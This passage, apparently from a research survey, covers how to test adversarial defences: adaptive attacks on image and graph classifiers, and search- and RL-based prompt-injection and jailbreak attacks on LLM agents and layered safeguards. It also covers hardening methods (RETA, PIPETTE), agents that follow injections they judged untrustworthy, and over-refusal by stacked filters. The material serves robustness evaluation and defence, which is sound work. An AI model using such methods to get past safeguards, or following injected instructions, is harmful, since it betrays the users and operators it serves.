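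Long chains of computation can also make a gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. PixelDefend uses a generative model to change each image, step by step, into a more probable one before classifying it. Its developers thought attacking the whole system was impractical because the gradient would vanish through all the steps, and they claimed 46% accuracy. An attack that approximated the gradient reduced accuracy to 9%.

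Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, succeeding 45% of the time on handwritten digits. The attacks did not disprove the claims of the other two defences, which both train the classifier on adversarial examples. The more robust of the two generates these examples by repeatedly attacking the classifier as it learns, an approach called robust optimization.

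### Defences that had already passed adaptive tests

Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, picking each to illustrate a different idea, and circumvented all of them. Most were no more accurate under attack than an ordinary classifier. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

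The attacks used only well-known techniques, so the developers could have found them. Many had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without asking what their own defence relied on. Others had the attack maximize the wrong quantity. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, because classifiers train on it. With three labels, it can rank two altered images in the wrong order:

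| | Correct label | Second label | Third label | Cross-entropy | Margin | Classifier is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.10 | right |
| Second image | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.10 | wrong |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can choose an image that the model still classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. Ranking the images by margin, the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, puts them in the right order. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss function, an attack can fail even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and finds the highest possible loss.

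Attacks on the classifier's internal representation often defeated detectors, which try to recognize adversarial inputs. The attacker picks an ordinary image from another class and alters his own image until both produce nearly the same activations in the network's inner layers. The altered image then causes little of the unusual internal activity that some detectors look for.

Tramèr and colleagues successfully attacked thirteen defences, each with a simpler attack than the defence's developers had tried. They began with plain gradient descent and added complications only when it failed, because the failures of a simple attack are easier to diagnose. A complicated defence often depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough. No single attack worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

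Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences for graph networks and found virtually no adaptive tests. Before running any experiments, they selected seven defences to test adaptively, usually the most cited of each kind. All seven lost much of the robustness their developers had reported, and several did worse than an ordinary network with no defence.

SVD-GCN keeps only the broad patterns in a network's links and discards fine detail, because an earlier attack, Nettack, had mostly disturbed the detail. Other attacks need not do the same. Mujkanovic and colleagues weighted each possible change by how well it matched the broad patterns, so their attack favoured changes that the defence would keep. The model's accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another. Another defence, ProGNN, had no such obvious weak point. Changes that worked against one training run of it failed against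 a run with a different random seed, so the researchers attacked several versions in turn until the changes no longer depended on the seed.

Some image defences change the input or the model's parameters each time they classify an image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine of these, along with the classifier underneath each one, in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. The figures below give accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for four of the defences.

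| Defence | Developers' figure | Re-test | Underlying classifier alone | Computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2 times |
| Input clean-up with a hand-written objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Input clean-up with an energy-based generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176 times |
| Input clean-up with a self-supervised objective | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518 times |

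The defence that scored best in the re-test, at 66.6%, added no robustness to its underlying classifier. The energy-based defence added 33.7 points, but it needed a lot of computation and was still much less robust than good classifiers that do no work at test time. Four of the nine defences made an already robust classifier weaker.

The test of the first defence was flawed because more than half the images it used were unaltered. The defence's developers ran AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, on the underlying classifier and passed the resulting images to the defended one. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find an adversarial one, and it fails against the underlying classifier on 53.9% of images. On 1,000 test images, this method gave an accuracy of 60.9%, whereas attacking every image and passing on the strongest result gave 52.2%.

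### Twelve language-model defences

When attention moved to language models, researchers mostly went back to fixed lists of known attacks, or ran a generic search with a small budget. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They used four kinds of attack:

- Gradient search estimates which token swaps would bring the model closer to a harmful reply. In its usual form it makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to write 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider it unreliable and used it against only one defence.
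- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. It makes 32 separate sessions of five tries at each target and sees the reply and a score after every try. Training then shifts its parameters toward whatever scored well.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising injections and has a language model write improved versions, eight at a time. A second model scores the results from 1 to 10.
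- Over 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

Seven of the defences protect an agent from prompt injection without changing the agent's model. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are separate filters, and MELON compares two runs of the agent. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were as follows:

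| Defence | Fixed template succeeded | Evolutionary search succeeded | Median queries when it did | User tasks the agent completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
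| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but testing with the fixed template didn't show how resistant it was. The template had a 0% success rate against both PIGuard and MELON, while search raised the attack success rate to 71% against PIGuard and 89% against MELON. However, the agent completed barely half as many of its users' tasks with PIGuard as without it.

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3 70B with extra training against injections. Its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time. The search succeeded 96% of the time. Outside AgentDojo, reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, which adds optimized instructions to the prompt, and gradient search succeeded in 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both train the model on examples of attacks.

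The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, asks a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. An attack had to pass this check and also make the protected model do a different task. The attacking model failed at first, but midway through training it found a few inputs that partly worked and quickly refined them. By the end, it bypassed the check every time, and the protected model did the attacker's tasks with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

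The search was less successful against GPT-5 Mini, succeeding 75% of the time with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences such as Spotlighting add no robustness, but the drop from 75% to 47% does not fit that conclusion well. Chance may account for part of the drop, because they report large differences between runs of the search and made only one run per scenario. They expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini, but they did not try one.

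The contest results suggest they are right about the search's limits. On the 29 scenarios that both methods attempted, the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. However, this compares one run of a program with hundreds of people. Of the three people who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The participants also did not know which defence was in place, if any, so their attacks were query-adaptive but not defence-aware.

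The twelve defences do not cover every approach. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

### Whether the simulated attacker is too strong

A developer might object that these tests give the attacker unlimited computing power and information no real attacker would have, such as a filter's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence does not work if it can be broken with a few days of ordinary computing.

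The results also weaken the objection about computing. Successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro needed a median of 13 to 46 queries, and no model's median exceeded 110. An individual could send that many by hand. The objection applies more strongly to the reinforcement-learning results, because that attacker made 160 tries at each target, not counting repeated rounds of training.

The objection about scores is stronger. Nasr and colleagues fed the filters' scores and alarms back to the search, and the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran. Someone who plants text in a stranger's email sees none of this. He may be able to practise on his own copy of the agent. The pages built against SnapGuard, for example, worked on an agent the attacker had never queried. But practice is harder if the company keeps its filter private.

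The objection undermines the use of these rates as forecasts. A 90% success rate under generous conditions does not mean that 90% of real attacks will succeed, and Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a limited protection against unskilled attackers. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that attacks by someone ignorant of the defence matter in practice, because real attackers rarely know everything. But a developer who claims robustness against an attacker with access to scores and several hundred queries has to withdraw the claim when such an attacker succeeds. To claim robustness only against an attacker without scores, the developer needs to test against that attacker with the same effort.

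### Signs of a weak test

Some results are suspicious because a competent attack could not produce them. An attacker who may change an image without limit can replace it with a picture of something else, so the attack's success rate should reach 100%. The success rate should also rise as the permitted change grows. *Obfuscated Gradients* treats a failure to meet either expectation as evidence that the attack is faulty.

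For language models, a tester can raise the number of queries instead. If the success rate stops rising, the attack may have found everything there is to find, or the search may be stuck. The evolutionary search by Nasr and colleagues usually levelled off after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. People succeeded in the scenarios where it had failed, so in those cases the search was stuck.

A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is another warning, since a white-box attacker can also run the black-box attack. In the original results for thermometer encoding, the white-box attack left the classifier 80% accurate, but a black-box attack using images built against a different classifier left it only 67% accurate. When Croce and colleagues re-tested another defence, an attack that used only predicted labels left it 66.6% accurate, down from the reported 79.2%.

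For the same reason, an attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single large step, and random sampling should not find failures that a gradient attack misses. One defence, which randomly switches off some of a network's neurons, was originally tested only with single-step attacks. An attack with many steps, each using the average of ten gradients, reduced its accuracy to 0%. A test can show none of these warning signs and still be weak, because they mostly reveal attacks that optimise their objective poorly and are less likely to reveal attacks that optimise the wrong objective.

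Tests of language models often use another model to grade whether a reply is harmful, and this grader can make mistakes. If it misses real successes, the defence looks stronger than it is. If it wrongly reports a success in 1% of failed attempts, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 800 failed attempts is over 99.9%. Searching for attacks makes this worse, because the search favours whatever scores highly, including replies that the grader misjudges. In one version of the StruQ test, where the attacker could also choose the phrase that the model had to produce, the attacker learned to repeat a string many times. The model then tended to echo the string, which earned a high score but was weak evidence about the defence.

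Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their attacks by hand. AgentDojo's check, an ordinary program that looks at what the agent did, also failed in some cases during the contest, and human judges decided the appeals. But contestants have no reason to appeal when the check wrongly counts their attack as a success, so appeals mostly correct errors that favour the defence.

### How much the choice of attack matters

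An attack that works well on one defence may work poorly on another, even within a single family of attacks. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied this in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, using simulated robots that learn to run or hop. The attacker slightly alters the robot's sensor readings and uses reinforcement learning to find which alterations do the most harm. How well it learns depends on settings such as the learning rate. The researchers tried 432 combinations of settings for one type of attacker against six defences and picked the strongest 5%, about 22, for each defence. These sets had little in common. A tester who tunes an attack on one defence and reuses the settings on another will therefore often run a weak attack without noticing.

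The type of attacker mattered as well. A defence called PA-ATLA, applied to a simulated walking robot, earned a reward of 5,781 when nobody interfered. The table shows the lowest reward to which each of three types of learned attacker reduced it, after tuning:

| Attacker | Lowest reward | Share of the undisturbed reward |
|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | 4,701 | 81% |
| PA-AD | 3,737 | 65% |
| Robust SARSA | 1,624 | 28% |

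A tester who used only SA-RL would have judged this defence fairly robust. But against another defence on a different robot, SA-RL was the strongest of the three attacks and Robust SARSA the weakest, so a tester cannot rely only on the strongest attack in this table.

Averaging over attackers also hides catastrophic failures. In one comparison of five trained robots, the robot with the highest average reward failed catastrophically against some of the 432 attackers, while another never did. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum, or the average over the worst few per cent of attackers. Their full test used 2,328 attackers for each robot, compared with 30 to about 200 in earlier work. The results favoured the defence they were proposing, so an independent repeat would be useful, though the finding about settings does not depend on which defence came first.

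For jailbreaks, the number of messages the attacker may send is a similar choice. An attacker allowed several messages can still stop after one, so his best success rate is at least as high as that of an attacker limited to one. A low success rate in single-message tests therefore doesn't show how the model handles a request that someone builds up over several turns. Nasr and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Li, Han and colleagues that language-model defences were not yet robust to people who build up requests this way.

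Since no single attack is reliably the best, testers of image classifiers run several and keep the attacker's best result for each image. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and another on images 4 to 8. A tester who reported only the highest success rate of any single attack would report 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 80% of the images.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues built alternatives from a larger pool of attacks. Their method repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack most improves the combined result per query. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries, because running them longer rarely helps. The researchers tested the combinations on 13 defences not used to build them. When the attacker could spread a change over the whole image and the tester measured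 its overall size, the new combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 with 4,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under another measure, which adds up the changes to all the pixels, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000.

Which defence looks best also depends on how much the attacker is allowed to change the input. One classifier may resist small changes well but lose accuracy quickly as they grow, while another declines slowly. When Scionis and colleagues varied the permitted size of change in a standard public ranking, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under one measure. They recommend plotting accuracy against every size of change, so that readers don't have to rely on a ranking at one arbitrary size.

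The public ranking excludes classifiers that give no useful gradients, make random choices or run an optimization for each image. Those features misled standard attacks in 2018 and 2022. A fixed package can work well on the remaining classifiers, so these results may be compatible with the view of Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Scionis and colleagues measure how close each combination comes to the best result from their whole pool of attacks, so an attack outside the pool could do better.

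## Hardening by training and by added filters

When an attack beats a defence, the defence's developer can train the system on similar attacks or add a filter that blocks them, then attack the new version and compare it with the old one. What the comparison shows depends heavily on where the training attacks came from and how closely the test attacks resemble them.

### Training on the worst input a search can find

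Ordinary training looks for parameters that keep a model's average loss low. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep it low even after an attacker has altered every input:

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x′, y) ], where the maximum runs over all x′ within distance ε of x.

As in testing, an attack stands in for the exact maximum. For an image classifier, one training step works as follows:

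1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run a gradient attack on each image against the current model, keeping every change within ε.
3. Measure the loss on the altered images and adjust the parameters slightly to lower it.
4. Discard the altered images, so that the next batch faces a new attack on the updated model.

Suppose a classifier looks at two pixel values, a and b, and computes z = 2a − b. A higher z means more confidence in the correct label, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)). The image has a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the attacker may change each value by up to 0.1, in steps of 0.025. Each step lowers a and raises b:

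| Steps taken | a | b | z | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.465 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.554 |

After four steps the attack reaches the limit, where the loss is at its true maximum. The developer then adjusts the weights, say from 2 and −1 to 2.09 and −0.89, and the loss on the altered image falls to 0.517.

If the search had stopped after one step, the developer would have taken the worst loss to be 0.465. Any error from an incomplete search is an underestimate, because the maximum over all permitted images is at least as high as the loss on any one of them. The usual image settings in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) have the same ratio of step size to limit as the example, 2/255 to 8/255, but they allow ten steps. Real networks need the extra steps because the gradient changes direction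 as the image changes. Even then, the search can stop at an image where no small change raises the loss, although another image within the limit has a higher loss.

Training lowers the loss that the search finds. This can happen because the worst permitted image does less harm, which is what the developer wants, or because a short search no longer finds that image. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step method, N-FGSM, with ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With changes of up to 8/255, the two methods have similar accuracy under AutoAttack, at 22.7% and 23.8%. At 32/255, accuracy is 0.0% with the one-step method and 4.1% with the ten-step method. Each inner step needs its own gradient, so ten steps multiply the compute needed for training by roughly eleven.

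Even a thorough inner search covers only the training images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows robust overfitting in a network trained with ten-step attacks: its accuracy under attack on new images peaks partway through training and then falls.

### Robust accuracy on images

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers from the public ranking RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The most robust of the 186 on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% when AutoAttack may change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The attack therefore makes the classifier mislabel about 18 more of every 100 images, and a better attack could raise that number. In the 2018 tests of obfuscated gradients, adversarial training gave about 50% accuracy under attack.

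The figure may not be the current record. The CIFAR-10 models Bunzel compared date from 2024 or earlier, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network as number one on the same ranking.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on CIFAR-10, 5.9 points above the most robust one. The gap is larger on harder datasets, where the ten most robust models average 13 points below the best ordinary model on ImageNet and 21 points below it on CIFAR-100. Some of this gap comes from older or smaller architectures, not adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, all 98 robust models average 12.0 points below the best ordinary model. The average gap falls to 7.6 points for the 96 that Bunzel could compare with an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

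### Training on a collection of attacks

A developer can also gather attacks once and train on that fixed collection, with no inner search. In the two-pixel example, the collection might include the altered image (0.4, 0.5), which was the worst one when b had a weight of −1. Training on it raises that weight, perhaps eventually to +1. The attacker then does best by lowering both values to (0.4, 0.3), where the loss is 0.287, compared with 0.241 on the stored image. The stored image is no longer the worst one because training changed the model.

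Developers of language-model agents mostly train them on collections of attacks, because searching for new attack text at every training step would take far too long. A good collection can still help a great deal. He et al. tested this in June 2026 with their RETA defence. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections against the undefended agent, and kept every injection that worked. They then trained the agent on these injections, rewarding it for finishing the user's task, ignoring the attacker's, and reasoning explicitly about whether each action followed from the user's request.

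The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a small model. The fixed test attacks come from families absent from training, and the evolutionary search is the kind Nasr and colleagues used.

| Training | Unseen fixed attacks succeeded | Evolutionary search succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| On fixed attack templates only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
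| On attacks from the trained attacker | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA, with reasoning and separate rewards | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Training on templates did little to harden the agent and made it worse at its job. Most of the improvement came from training on better attacks. Adding the reasoning and separate rewards then more than halved the search attack's success rate. Across six query-adaptive attacks, the average success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.9% on Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.8% on Llama-3.1-8B. Fixed attacks succeeded against the hardened Llama model 1.8% of the time, down from 13.5%.

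In several of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that the injected task was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The training had rewarded the reasoning and the final outcome but included no check that each action followed from the reasoning before it.

### Many attacks, few techniques

A larger collection of injections is not always better for training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, each of which trains a language model to write injections. On 560 practice tasks, PISmith broke Qwen3-4B in 68.75% and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke it in 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 other tasks with three attacks absent from the training. Two of these attacks revised their injections over up to 250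 tries.

They judged each copy by whichever of the three attacks succeeded most often. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's task in 19 of the 40 cases, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. They repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method, in which the agent learns to imitate what it did when no injection was present. They also tested a collection from their own attack tool, which is part of a system called PIPETTE. The table gives the number of cases out of 40 in which the strongest attack succeeded:

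| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models but gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons. However, only the gap in the top row, 19 against 11, is large, and the others are one or two cases. Even a gap that wide would arise about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good and the results were independent samples. The cases were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the team chose them because simple attacks had already worked in them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are decent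 evidence that more attacks need not mean a better defence, but weak evidence that PISmith's collection is worse than RL-Hammer's.

He and colleagues think the attack tools repeat themselves. A tool is rewarded whenever an injection works, so once it finds one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, the reward does little to push it toward another. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their attacker satisfied such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. If an agent has ten weaknesses and a collection of attacks exploits two of them 7,000 times, training on that collection may fix only those two.

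To test this idea, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection redirected the agent. They then used dictionary learning, which breaks many descriptions into a small set of recurring parts, to obtain a list of techniques. Another language model scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. On Qwen3-4B, the score for PIPETTE's techniques reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's levelled off near 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early in training.

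PIPETTE's attack tool uses the same score as a reward:

extra reward = (1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − score).

A working injection earns a bonus of up to 1 if its technique is unfamiliar, and almost no bonus if the technique is already on the list. The developers rebuild the list regularly, so a new technique soon stops earning the bonus.

The agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks did best in every row of the table, which fits the team's account. But PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. The team do not claim that lack of variety is the only cause. No one has checked the language model's scores against human judgement.

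An earlier experiment with RETA also supports the theory less than it seems to. He et al. ran an attacker with and without a reward for variety, and trained a fresh agent on the attacks from each phase of the run. With the reward, the success rate of an unseen attack fell from 50% against the first agent to 20% against the last. Without it, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. The best agent from each run therefore had the same 20% rate.

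### What the hardened agents withstood

The complete PIPETTE system also scores each word of the agent's output during training. The developer knows which text is the injection, so he can calculate how likely each word would be if the agent had been told to ignore that text and how likely if it had been told to obey it. Training rewards words that fit the instruction to ignore the injection and penalizes words that fit the instruction to obey it. The agent can then learn which of its words followed the injection, whereas a single score for the whole task would not distinguish an agent that obeyed the attacker from one that gave up.

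On the same 40 cases, the researchers ran two searches that revise an injection after each failure: TAP, which follows several lines of revision and drops the weak ones, and the evolutionary search. They compared PIPETTE with two earlier defences that also train the agent, MetaSecAlign and SecOPD:

| Model and defence | TAP succeeded | Evolutionary search succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
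| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

These reductions are large, barely affect ordinary use, and hold against attacks that learn from the agent's replies. But the attacks were query-adaptive, not defence-aware. He and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker knows the defence, yet they ran the attack searches with standard instructions and no description of PIPETTE. An attacker who knew that the agent checks each action against the user's request could concentrate on making the injected task look like part of that request.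 The attacking language model was also small, with 4 billion parameters, and had about 250 tries, compared with up to 800 in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. RETA's results are not independent confirmation, because the same four researchers produced both systems and tested them on much the same tasks.

PIPETTE and RETA both collect attacks against the original model and train once, so neither looks for weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model, which is the one a real attacker would face. Repeating the cycle would bring the method closer to the minimum-of-maximum formula, because each round would collect attacks against the latest version. But a second round may be hard to start, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets almost no rewards to learn from.

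Large companies also harden agents with automated attackers. He et al. say it is common practice in industry to combine such attackers with adversarial training. They cite 2025 accounts from OpenAI about "continuously hardening" its ChatGPT Atlas agent and from Google about defending its Gemini models.

### The arithmetic of layers

Instead of changing the model, a developer can put several filters around it. Suppose each of two filters misses 1% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01% of attacks. If the same attacks get past both, the pair misses 1% and the second filter adds nothing. The general formula is

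both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. With both rates at 1%, this becomes 0.0001 + 0.0099ρ. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint miss rate to about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent filters.

Such a small correlation is hard to detect. In a test with 1,000 attacks, we would expect 0.1 to get past both filters if the filters are independent and 1.1 if the correlation is 0.1, so seeing none would be unsurprising in either case.

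Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured dependence among seven safeguards, mainly around the older model Vicuna-7B. The safeguards included filters that look for unusual text, probes that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful requests and replies. The attacks were single-message jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests.

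Attacking two safeguards separately shows whether the same harmful requests succeed against both, but some requests succeed more often whatever the safeguard because the model is more likely to comply with them. To allow for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times with no safeguard. The correlation between the outcomes of two runs averaged 0.62. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so none was clearly higher than repetition alone would produce. The difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the average correlation.

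The attacker in this experiment also optimizes a new prompt against each safeguard, so the safeguards are tested on different prompts, while the formula for joint misses requires the same prompts for both. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 prompts through every safeguard, two filters had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked anything and both passed along the model's own reply. Running the prompts with no safeguard reveals such cases.

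Only an attack on the assembled layers shows what they do together. Six of the safeguards, without the guard model, had attack success rates between 65% and 75% when tested separately, compared with 74% for the bare model. There are several ways to predict the combined rate:

| Method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate rates | 14% |
| Count the requests that succeeded against all six separately | 47% |
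| Attack the six together | 57% |

Assuming that the layers fail independently would have made them look four times as effective as they were. Estimates that accounted for shared failures were much closer but still too optimistic. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested six stacks on Vicuna, and in all five that left enough successful attacks for a comparison, the real attack success rate was higher than these estimates.

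Stacking safeguards also increases refusals of harmless requests. Vicuna alone refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. The seven safeguards, tested separately, refused 60% between them, but the full stack refused 83%, because some layers changed the prompt or the reply in ways that caused new refusals. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, the stack refused 398. It reduced the attack success rate to 2%, but the guard model alone reduced it to 3%.

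Alotaibi and Ahmed tested only two 7-billion-parameter models, so their percentages may not apply to current products. Their method also works poorly on strong filters, because a correlation between misses means little when there are hardly any misses. For the 1% filters in the example, a developer would probably have to attack the assembled system.

### Reading a before-and-after comparison

A developer can test whether a system learned from its training attacks by repeating them after hardening. But this is little evidence about other attacks, and training can even make those more successful. In a pilot study for RETA, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on fixed templates and on RL-Hammer's injections. The agent got better at resisting attacks like those in its training data, but the success rate of an unseen family of injections rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

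An attack can be more or less "unseen" because it can be new in its wording, its technique, the task it targets or the way the attacker searches for it. PIPETTE's training and test tasks do not overlap, but they share tools for email, calendars, banking and files. RETA's test was tougher because it used a different set of tasks with different tools. Fixed attacks succeeded 9.1% of the time in that test, down from 58.6%.

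A new search method can undo much of the benefit. The guard model that let through 3% of attempts by an evolutionary search let through 19% when a language model rewrote the requests instead, even though the language model tried about 24 candidates per request and the evolutionary search tried about 720. The evolutionary search added framing sentences around an unchanged request, and the guard model recognized the request, whereas the language model changed the request itself.

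Hardening may also make attacks take more work without preventing them. Successful attacks on RETA took a median of 19 rounds of revision, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign. This difference is weak evidence of a useful delay, because the median for RETA rests on about seven successes in 240 attempts and a "round" means something different in each attack. The median also leaves out every attack that failed. If hardening stopped all the slow attacks and none of the quick ones, the median would fall even though the system had become safer. A curve showing the share of targets broken after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries, with and without the defence, would avoid this problem.

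An agent that completes fewer tasks is harder to hijack. In the PIPETTE experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's worst attack success rate was 15% after imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks and 25% after reinforcement learning on the same attacks. But the imitation-trained agent completed only 15.5% of harmless tasks and the reinforcement-trained agent 29.9%, compared with 40.2% before training. A fair comparison has to include completion rates both for harmless tasks and for the user's task during an attack. On Qwen3.6-27B, for instance, PIPETTE barely affected harmless tasks, but under TAP the share of user tasks completed fell from 97.5% to 87.5%.

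Measurements from before and after hardening also have to come from the same set-up. The RETA and PIPETTE papers both report how many of the same 97 harmless tasks Llama-3.1-8B completes with and without MetaSecAlign. With the defence, completion falls from 48.5% to 46.4% in RETA and from 40.2% to 29.9% in PIPETTE. Someone who compared RETA's undefended figure with PIPETTE's hardened one would overstate the drop by more than eight percentage points.

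## What follows when an attack fails

The TAP attack failed in all 40 cases against the Llama-3.1-8B model that He and colleagues hardened with PIPETTE. Its true success rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible after 40 failures.

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely this becomes, and it falls to 5% when

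(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than one test in twenty would end without a success, so 3/n is an upper limit on p at 95% confidence.

With 40 tries, the limit is 7.5%. TAP had succeeded in 3 of the same 40 cases against the undefended model, which is also 7.5%, so this result alone is weak evidence that hardening helped. The much larger drops on the other two models are better evidence.

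### What the limit assumes

The rule of three depends on four assumptions:

- **Independent draws.** Sending one jailbreak with 40 different requests is not 40 independent tries, because a jailbreak that fails on one request will probably fail on similar ones. An automated search that revises its attack 800 times and never succeeds counts as one failed search.
- **One fixed attack generator.** The rate p belongs to a particular source of attacks, such as a program with fixed settings. Another source has its own p.
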